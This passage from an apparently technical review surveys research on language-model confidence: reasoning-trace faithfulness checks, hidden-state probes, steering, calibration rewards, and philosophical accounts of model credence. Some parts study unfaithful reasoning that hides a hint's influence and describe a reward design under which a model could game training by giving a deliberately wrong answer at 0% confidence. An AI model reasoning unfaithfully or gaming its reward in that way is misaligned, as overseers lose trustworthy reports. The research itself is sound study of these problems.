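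Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to be an exception because its ratings had almost no correlation with its decisions across all the prompts. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the relationship reversed when Claude had to rely on its own knowledge. But for obscure facts under the two prompts described above, the correlation was −0.587, so Claude tended to accept the document when its confidence was lower. The overall correlation also includes a prompt that required models to follow the document and rate their confidence in it. Combining ratings with different meanings could explain much of the apparent exception.

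### When the trace is informative

The case for trusting a trace is strongest when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. Each token gets a fixed amount of computation, so a long calculation may require the model to write down intermediate results and use them later. Uncertainty about one of those results can then affect the answer.

R1's results on GPQA-Diamond fit this account, because the text and the internal measures improved at almost the same rate. The probe alone would be weak evidence, since Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Redux and it was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, so it might have missed an early answer. But forced answers, which need no training, gave almost the same result.

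*Why2Speak* (2026) found that models that can either act or abstain decide late in their reasoning. Probes placed a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision with AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.68, about what the prompt text alone allowed, compared with 0.976 at the end. By then, however, the probe may only be detecting a decision that the model has already written down. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* similarly found that forced answers to its calculation problems usually became and stayed correct only near the end of the trace.

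*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured the probability of each trace's final answer after each tenth of the trace. The probability rose in nearly all the models, which suggests that they hadn't fixed their answers at the start. This doesn't prove that they reached their answers by sound reasoning, because the probability of a trace's own final answer tends to rise whether or not the reasoning is sound.

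Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy more where the timing of the text and the activations agreed less (correlation −0.42). On a planning benchmark called ProsQA, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was 98.3% accurate, but text and activations agreed on only 32.9% of steps. ProsQA strongly influenced the overall correlation, and a rank correlation was not significant. Still, the benefit of reasoning isn't enough to show that the trace reveals when the model settled on its answer, because the steps may be necessary early on and unnecessary later.

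### Practical checks

Several checks need only the ability to edit a prompt or a trace. They test for different forms of unfaithful reasoning, so it helps to decide first which form is the concern.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer before the trace and after each step | Whether the final answer was available early | Whether the model had committed to it |
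| Replace the whole trace with an ellipsis | Whether the model needs the trace to give the same answer | Whether it would follow a trace that contradicted its answer |
| Put a mistake into the trace | Whether the answer follows the text | Whether the model had an answer before it wrote |
| Replace one passage and keep the rest | Whether that passage affects the answer | Whether other passages repeat the same information |
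| Remove a suspected hint and resample | Whether the hint changes the answers | Whether other parts of the prompt also influence them |

Forcing the model to answer before it reasons is a good first check because it takes the least compute. If the model gives the same answer before and after reasoning, and a few resampled runs also agree, hedges in the trace are weak evidence that the model was undecided. If the early answer differs from the final one, and still differs when the forcing text is reworded, the reasoning probably affected the answer.

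To test a suspected hint, researchers should sample several answers with it and several without it, then read the traces that end in the hinted answer. Comparing one run of each can't separate the hint's effect from ordinary variation between runs. If the hint makes an answer more common but few of those traces mention it, researchers shouldn't use the doubt expressed in them to estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

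If the answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake into the trace, the model may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. The result can also depend on whether the model has to answer at once, as it did with the mistakes that Zhou, Rong and Lin planted. Researchers should therefore run the test both with an immediate answer and with further reasoning.

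## Reading confidence from hidden states and training models to report it

The checks in the previous section use only text. Researchers who also have a model's activations, often called its hidden states, can look for an estimate of correctness that the model never writes down. Some then train models to state such an estimate, and others reward models directly for accurate confidence.

### Training and testing a correctness probe

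A probe for correctness, unlike Boppana and colleagues' probe for the coming answer, has to learn from traces labelled right or wrong.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built correctness probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They collected traces for 10,000 TriviaQA questions and had another language model grade the answers. At the last token before each answer they saved the activations h, and fitted

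p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector w holds the learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The researchers picked the layer using separate TriviaQA questions, then tested the probe on new questions from TriviaQA and three other factual benchmarks. The table compares the probe with the confidence Qwen3-14B stated on the same traces.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
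|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison on TriviaQA favours the probe because it was trained on labelled answers from that benchmark. Recalibrating the stated confidence on TriviaQA lowered its ECE there to 0.013. But on the other three benchmarks, the recalibrated confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe, which was also trained only on TriviaQA.

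The probe worked less well outside factual questions. On the maths problems in MATH-500, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

A probe can also score well on a test without detecting what it is meant to detect. Activations from the same question resemble each other, so if a question has traces in both the training and test sets, the probe can succeed by identifying the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by splitting its data by question. A probe may also rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format fully explained this result.

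A probe that works in one situation may fail in another. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a probe before and after a user pushed back on a model's answers. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649, because after the pushback it tracked the answer the model kept, whether or not that answer was true. Further training can also change the signal. Li, Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reversed the meaning of token confidence, so anyone using a probe should retest it whenever the model changes.

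### Why a readable signal may go unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes. For example, a probe might detect that a question is about chemistry and give a low probability of a correct answer because the model often gets chemistry wrong. The model could still not use that connection when it rates its own confidence.

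Quite different directions in the activations can also work well as readouts of the same concept, and the model may use none of them. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found directions for concepts such as honesty by comparing activations on stories that expressed the concept with activations on stories that expressed its opposite. With eight stories on each side, the directions classified new stories well (median AUROC 0.81 to 0.93). But two directions for the same concept, built from different stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical.

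To find out whether a signal matters to the model, researchers have to change it and watch what happens. In steering, they add a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. For confidence, v is usually the average activation on high-confidence examples minus the average on low-confidence ones.

### Computing confidence before anyone asks

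*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used steering and several other interventions to find where a confidence rating comes from. Most of its experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions without a reasoning trace. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon after which the model gave its rating. A token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier text, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the rating instructions.

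Changing the activations at the line break should change the rating if the model has already stored a confidence estimate there, but should have little effect if the model works out its confidence only on request.

| Intervention | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added a high- or low-confidence direction at one token | Ratings moved the expected way at the line break and the final colon, but not at the token after the line break |
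| Patching | Erased the answer's content, then restored the original activations at one token | The line break restored part of the original rating, and the final colon nearly all of it |
| Noising | Replaced the activations at one token with an average | Partly disrupted the rating at both places |
| Swapping | Inserted line-break activations from a question with a different confidence | Ratings moved towards that question's rating |
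| Blocking | Stopped the final colon from drawing on chosen tokens | Blocking the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings, and blocking the question and answer about 10%, the same as a control |

The line break had its effect in earlier layers than the final colon did, as expected if the model stores an estimate and retrieves it later. Swapping is the most informative test because the line break might have stored the answer itself rather than confidence in it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence changed the ratings less, and in no particular direction.

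The blocking result is weaker. Even when the final colon couldn't use information from the line break, most ratings stayed the same, and the block had no effect with a longer prompt. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues suggest that the information can travel through the tokens in between. They call stored confidence the dominant route in these settings but not the only one.

They also tested whether the rating merely repeats the token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38% (another analysis in the paper gives about 75%). The rating therefore reflects other information, which the researchers interpret as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average log-probability did, with an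 AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75, so some of the extra information may be unrelated to correctness.

In the same experiments, probes could read both correctness and confidence from the token after the line break, but steering and patching there had no effect, so the model seems not to use the signal at that token.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model that writes a trace before its answer. Patching and swapping again pointed to the line break. Adding noise to it had no clear effect, which they attribute to copies of the information elsewhere in the trace.

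### Changing internal confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a stored confidence estimate affects a model's decisions or only its confidence rating. Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. It declined 66.5% of them when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

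Part of that effect follows from how they built the direction. They contrasted questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the direction already contained information about declining. The experiment shows that the direction controls the choice but can't fully separate confidence from willingness to answer.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* by building a direction from one behaviour and testing it on another. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, from the Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. In each trace they marked the answer proposals, sentences in which the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the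 models proposed it five to nine times on average.

After each proposal, the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, and they built the direction from the high and low ratings. They then applied it at proposals without asking for a rating. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "wait", "but" or a similar backtracking word by 0.36 to 0.42, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34.

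They also built a direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. This direction changed backtracking about as much as the other one but changed confidence ratings much less. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. A model can evidently become less likely to backtrack without rating its confidence much higher, which is another reason not to treat "wait" as a direct measure of confidence.

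When the researchers kept steering after a mid-trace proposal, steering toward higher confidence removed an average of 4.2 later proposals and 1,323 tokens, and steering toward lower confidence added 4.8 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little, but they had selected steering strengths that kept it close to the original. The experiment in the next table is a better test of how steering affects accuracy, because it used one weak setting for every model. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

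| Model | Steering from the start: length, accuracy | Steering after 5,000 tokens: length, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2%, −2.3 points | −7.1%, −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 | −8.4%, −0.4 points | −3.0%, +0.4 points |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | −20.0%, −1.2 points | −10.4%, −0.7 points |

Most traces never change their answer, so removing later checks usually does no harm. The harm was greater on hard problems. Steering from the start lowered Olmo's accuracy on the AIME 2026 maths competition from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model became too confident at early steps where backtracking would have helped.

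Steering confidence up also made the wording of proposals firmer, and steering it down made the wording more doubtful, so hedges can reflect an internal signal in these models.

Cheng and colleagues point out that changing a model's behaviour by steering along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction without steering. Steering changed the behaviour of all three models. Without it, activations along the direction correlated with stopping in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but not in the distilled model.

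### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Someone who sees only a model's text can't use a probe, so Xi and colleagues used theirs to create training data. They sampled 20 traces for each training question, scored each trace with the probe, and replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate, both inside the trace and at the end. Another model checked that the wording still matched the new number. They then trained the base version of each model, which hadn't had reasoning training, on 10,000 of these traces.

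In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The correct answer was Glasgow. The probe gave 0.665, so the confidence in the rewritten trace is 66%.

| Model | ECE on TriviaQA: before → after | Average ECE on the other three benchmarks: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.178 → 0.024 | 0.542 → 0.113 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.247 → 0.029 | 0.634 → 0.140 |

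Accuracy also rose slightly. In Qwen, the same training without the replacement numbers left ECE at 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 elsewhere, so nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the replacement numbers.

Xi and colleagues compared the probe's estimates with a more obvious training target, the share of a question's samples that were correct. This share estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other benchmarks. They suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the hidden states. Some of the variation in the measured share is not reflected in the hidden states, so the model could only memorise it.

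The rewritten York trace changes only the number and keeps the original reasons, that the model has "heard this before" but isn't certain. Training on such text can teach a model to state a better number without teaching it to derive the number from its reasons. The method also inherits the probe's mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's estimates still averaged 0.67.

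### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train the confidence rating without a probe, but the usual reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, is not enough. With this reward, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence q the model states.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the reward. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is c − (q − c)². Its expected value is

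E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]
= p² − (q − p)²

The best rating for any answer is therefore q = p. With that rating the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.49 if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty can reward this strategy. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

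They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average ECE on six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, the ECE equals the error rate and the AUROC is 0.50, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. The calibration reward largely corrected this overconfidence on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other benchmarks, the average ECE was still high, at 0.21.

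The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before each rating. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained for correctness wrote the analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Different targets before and after thinking

The right confidence changes as the model works. Before thinking, the model can only estimate how often it solves questions like this one. Afterwards, it can also consider the specific trace and answer. CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains the model to rate its confidence at both points, with a different target for each. If 6 of 8 traces for a question are correct, the target for the first rating is 0.75 in all eight, and the target for the second is 1 in the six correct traces and 0 in the other two.

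The choice of target matters more for the second rating. Training the first rating on each trace's own outcome would add noise, but the best rating would still be 0.75, the average of those outcomes. Training the second rating on 0.75 would discourage the model from lowering its confidence after it notices a mistake.

The table gives results on maths problems like those used in training. For CALIBER it uses the second rating.

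| Training | 7 billion parameters: ECE, AUROC | 30 billion parameters: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211, 0.502 | 0.162, 0.528 |
| One rating, before thinking | 0.070, 0.681 | 0.023, 0.508 |
| One rating, after answering | 0.092, 0.753 | 0.029, 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 0.028, 0.806 | 0.022, 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly improved the smaller model. With the larger model, a single rating after the answer did nearly as well on these problems, though CALIBER was better calibrated on science and trivia questions.

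Finlay and colleagues tested the targets by swapping them. The swapped version had a higher ECE than CALIBER on all three benchmarks outside maths, at both model sizes. For the larger model, the training schedule may explain part of the difference, because the swapped version spent 400 of its 500 steps in the first stage of training, compared with 100 for CALIBER.

### When a model rarely states low confidence

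Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence ratings that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that before this training, three models rated their confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of their answers. The paper calls this starting distribution of ratings the confidence prior.

The paper also derives how slowly a rare rating becomes more common. If the model states confidence i with probability πᵢ, the gradient on that rating's score is

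πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for that rating and J is the average over all ratings. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times in 100 and 30% once. Under the Brier reward, the gradient towards the honest rating is about 0.004. It would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large, if the model used the two ratings equally often. With 16 samples per question, as in the training of R1-Zero, about 85% of the groups wouldn't contain the honest rating at all.

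The paper reports that Damani and colleagues' reward lowered ECE during the training of Qwen3-8B but didn't raise AUROC. In its final tests, however, average AUROC on maths benchmarks rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after. Confidence still changed too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). On a question the model solves 30% of the time, a correct response gets 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the model trains on low ratings as well as high ones. It learns the ratings from all responses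 but the reasoning only from correct ones.

Adding this stage before training with Damani and colleagues' reward reduced average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other benchmarks. AUROC rose by 0.04 on maths and 0.02 on the other benchmarks.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) may illustrate the same problem in supervised training. Its pre-registered plan set confidence targets from 5% to 95% based on how many of ten samples were correct, but kept only questions whose most common answer was right. That filter would remove most of the low targets, and the paper reports a negative result for this plan.

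### Reasoning or average difficulty?

Yang and colleagues warn that a model can look well calibrated just by recognising easy and hard questions, and this applies to these training methods too. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and always states the matching percentage as its confidence. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.81, about the same as CALIBER's. But it gives right and wrong traces for the same question the same rating.

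Xi and colleagues' probe comes fairly close to this. Among traces for the same question, its AUROC for separating right from wrong was 0.650 in Qwen and 0.637 in Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. The training labels for Qwen correlated at 0.987 with the question's average probe score, and replacing each trace's label with that average lowered ECE on the other benchmarks further, from 0.113 to 0.099. The model had learned mainly to state how likely it was to answer a question correctly.

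Damani and colleagues noticed that, although calibration had improved, the uncertainty analyses on maths problems were often generic and not tied to particular steps of the solution. Yang and colleagues likewise found that calibration training didn't make confidence depend more on the reasoning trace.

Confidence ratings also seem to reflect more than question difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) held difficulty constant across nine benchmarks and four models, and stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.74. Some of this may reflect which facts a particular model knows, since two questions can be equally hard in general but not for that model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ratings given after answering were modestly better than those given before, with the largest gains in maths,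 where the solution gives the model more to judge.

CALIBER's two ratings show how thinking changes the model's confidence. On the benchmarks outside maths, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small. The right and wrong answers also come from different questions, so the model may only have discovered while thinking that some questions were harder than they looked. A stronger test would compare the changes in right and wrong traces for the same question.

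A good estimate of difficulty may be enough to decide which questions to pass to a person or a stronger model. It can't pick the best of several answers to one question. When Xi and colleagues used their probe to pick among answers, the probe was about as accurate as a majority vote.

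## Deciding which measurement counts as the model's credence

A model's credence is its degree of belief that a proposition is true. A probe, a rating or an answer probability can predict whether an answer is right without being the model's credence. A credence guides what an agent does, changes when the agent gets relevant evidence, and fits with the agent's other credences. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of rain takes an umbrella, becomes less sure when the sky clears, and thinks there is about a 10% chance of a dry day.

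Economists measure people's credences by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. They propose looking inside the model for a representation that meets four standards, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
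- **Coherence.** It roughly obeys the laws of probability and doesn't change when a sentence is merely reworded.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a probe measures the model's credence. Probes that earlier researchers had chosen for accuracy scored above 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

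### Testing whether stated probabilities behave like credences

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities guide their decisions, without assuming anything about the models' preferences. They gave medical cases to GPT-5 at two effort levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

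If the model acts on the probability it states, its decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test, but the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to a prediction based on the stated probability reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high effort, compared with 15% for Llama. Choices should also shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly violated this rule in one.

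Some of the extra information may come from using separate conversations. If the model reasons afresh in each one, its statement and its decision are two noisy judgments of the same case, and two judgments together predict better than one, even when the model acts on the belief it forms in each conversation.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how stated confidence responds to evidence by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different passages. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 with no passage, 0.986 with a helpful one and 0.875 with a misleading one. It also fell to 0.861 with an irrelevant passage, which should have made no difference. But the model rated whatever answer it gave, and a passage can change that answer, so the averages don't measure how its credence in any one proposition changed. Both models are also old, though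 *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models from several families and years still fail to update accurately when they answer without reasoning.

A model's probabilities should also be coherent, meaning consistent with one another. If a model says that half of a group of patients are over 50, that 40% of those have a disease, and that 10% of the others do, it should give a patient of unknown age a 25% chance of having the disease. Yamin and colleagues tested this kind of coherence and found substantial errors in every model, including those whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue but often incoherent across separate ones. Within a dialogue, a model can calculate each new probability from those already stated, without holding a belief that persists across dialogues.

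Final-answer probabilities and resampled shares each add up to 1 across all possible answers to a question by construction. They therefore pass the simplest coherence test automatically, and an informative test has to compare values across separate questions.

### Defining credence by assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, build a credence from token probabilities. They start with the probability that the model answers "yes" to "Is it the case that p?", then refine it twice. Because a model can also agree by writing "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", they add up the probabilities of all such replies to get as(p). And because a model may decline to answer, which would make as(p) too low, they do the same for "no" and its equivalents to get ds(p), and define

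cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If 60% of the probability goes to assent, 15% to dissent and 25% to other replies, the credence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

The definition leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p". A rational model's comments on its own confidence should match its credence, and if the definition included those comments, the match would be partly automatic. The definition also doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. A model that gives 0.8 to both still has credences, though they are irrational. Herrmann and Levinstein disagree, because they treat incoherence as a reason to doubt that the model has a belief at all.

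The formula gives a number for any model, but Hofweber and colleagues don't think every model has beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are defective only if they predict text badly, so they aren't beliefs. Training that rewards truthfulness can change this. By the same argument, rewarding correct final answers might give a reasoning model beliefs about its answers, but not about the statements in its trace, which aren't rewarded for being true. The definition also covers only what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that lies.

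The formula is ambiguous for a reasoning model. It could apply to a reply the model is forced to give without a reasoning trace, or to a reply after one particular trace. If each trace that ends in "yes" counts as a long way of saying "yes", the formula gives the share of "yes" among all runs that end in "yes" or "no".

### The case against reports, agreement and output probabilities

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same formula, which they call the normalised bridge principle, without citing Hofweber and colleagues. "Probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to the proposition, which is what makes "yes" and "no" relevant, so there is no good reason to drop them. If a model gave 97% to "probably", 2% to "yes" and 1% to "no", the formula would return 0.67 from only 3% of its replies. Counting the hedges would require a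 common scale for, say, a 70% chance of "yes" and a 12% chance of "probably", and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to construct one. Equivalent questions can also get different probabilities, and nothing singles out one as the right wording.

Hofweber and colleagues' reason for excluding hedges explains why "I'm certain" shouldn't count as a stronger "yes", but the formula still leaves out most of the evidence when a model nearly always hedges. Their reason also doesn't address the objection about wording.

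Keeling and Street object to the other two measurements as well. A stated confidence is sampled randomly, so even a model with a definite credence reports it correctly only by chance. Measuring agreement among many answers reduces that problem, but the result depends on the temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens, neither of which is a fact about the model. They suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, usually 1. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect the model's credence.

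The argument about random sampling shows that a single report can miss the model's credence, but it doesn't show that reports are poor evidence. A bathroom scale that varies by a kilogram still gives useful information about weight, and repeated readings show how much it varies. The demand for a mechanism is harder to meet, but experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues partly meet it for stated confidence. Changing the activations where Gemma 3 27B had stored a confidence estimate changed the rating it later gave.

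Keeling and Street also ask whether models have credences at all, and conclude that it is plausible but unproven. Probes can predict whether a statement is true from a model's activations, but they could do that even if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with truth. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, as a claim about mental states that explain behaviour. They allow for exceptions, and *BASIL* (2025) is one, since it calls elicited probabilities "beliefs" but explicitly doesn't assume that they match internal states. Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports of having credences because training on human text could explain them away. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) later critically examined debunking arguments of this general kind.

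### Inferring one belief from many responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid choosing one privileged question by treating every response as a noisy sign of a single hidden number. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. For decision j, they assume

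logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), z is the latent belief between 0 and 1, and αⱼ and βⱼ stay the same across cases. They require βⱼ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the act more likely. The average stated probability is set equal to z. After fitting these values on some cases, they take new cases, infer z from part of the model's responses and predict the rest.

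For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second latent number barely improved the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate on types of instruction and subject areas the researchers had left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable.

In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance, measured above chance. For example, if the other responses together order 92% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone orders 88% correctly, it recovers (0.88 − 0.5) / (0.92 − 0.5), or about 90%.

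This is the best available reply to Keeling and Street's doubts about reports, because it shows that a single report contains most of the information needed to predict separate decisions. It doesn't show that z exists as a state inside the model, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The disagreement is partly about what a belief is. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, ties the concept of belief to behaviour, which makes this kind of evidence central. Someone looking for a mental state that causes the behaviour also needs evidence from the activations.

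### Before the trace, after it, or averaged over traces

The prompts told each model to reason before it responded, so the latent belief reflects what separate runs have in common. To measure how much runs differ, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then state a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation within a case.

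Asking again after the same trace removes only part of the variation, because the stated probability also varies between traces. Suppose the stated probabilities for a case have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the variance comes from the trace. If we estimate the average over traces from five statements after one trace, the standard error is 7.7 points. If we use one statement after each of five traces, it is 4.5 points.

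In a further test, a model's responses after one piece of reasoning helped predict its responses after another piece on the same case, but responses after the same piece were usually better predictors. So runs of one model share much of their apparent belief, but part of it is specific to each run.

This suggests that the candidate measurements describe different things. A forced answer before the trace describes the model before it has reasoned. The average over traces describes the model's weights together with the question. The state after the trace describes an instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context. If a credence has to guide action, it naturally belongs to the instance, because the run that acts has access only to its own trace.

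It is also odd to call the average a belief. Someone who works out 17 × 24 correctly 95% of the time has a reliable way of coming to believe that the answer is 408, but doesn't believe it with 95% confidence before doing the calculation. The average still matters, because a coherent agent's beliefs should have the martingale property too. In the example where sixty runs end in A and forty in B, a credence of 0.6 before the trace and 0.99 after it can be consistent with that property.

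Even so, an instance that knew about the other forty runs would have a reason to be less than 99% sure, and it could lower its stated confidence accordingly. The final-answer probability mainly reflects what the trace implies, so it is a poorer measure of the instance's credence than its stated confidence.

### Whether reasoning forms the belief or reveals it

If reasoning only revealed a belief that the model already had, different traces on the same question should lead to the same credence, apart from noise in the reporting. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment is evidence against this view in the cases they tested. The answers that models settle on before reasoning about easy questions are evidence for it, so the view can be right about some questions and not others.

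The branching experiment doesn't show that the reasoning formed the belief well. If the reasoning happens to include "fairly unlikely", the number after it may simply reflect that phrase. On the usual Bayesian account, an agent changes its credences by learning something. A trace adds no new facts about the world, only consequences of what the model already had. Hofweber and colleagues find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, and conclude that norms for updating don't yet apply to most of them. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should stay stable within a conversation but leave the question open. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* that a growing context can be read as a reasoning trace only if the model's belief changes consistently with it. They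 test this with questions on which any option is correct, so the model's skill at solving problems doesn't affect the result.

A third view is that the model has no single credence. Herrmann and Levinstein take this possibility seriously because a model might represent truth differently for different subjects. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a game in which a model is asked to secretly pick an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The apparent target can drift to another object while every answer stays consistent with the earlier ones. But the model had to choose the target itself and may never have settled on one, so this drift doesn't imply that its beliefs about facts are equally unstable.

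Framing effects are more direct evidence against a single credence. Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study acted at different levels of belief depending on whether the prompt described a probability threshold, penalties for errors or a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. No single credence combined with the stated rule can explain that. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model. One credence per run seems a reasonable description of such a model when it makes a one-off decision, although the coherence failures across separate questions remain.

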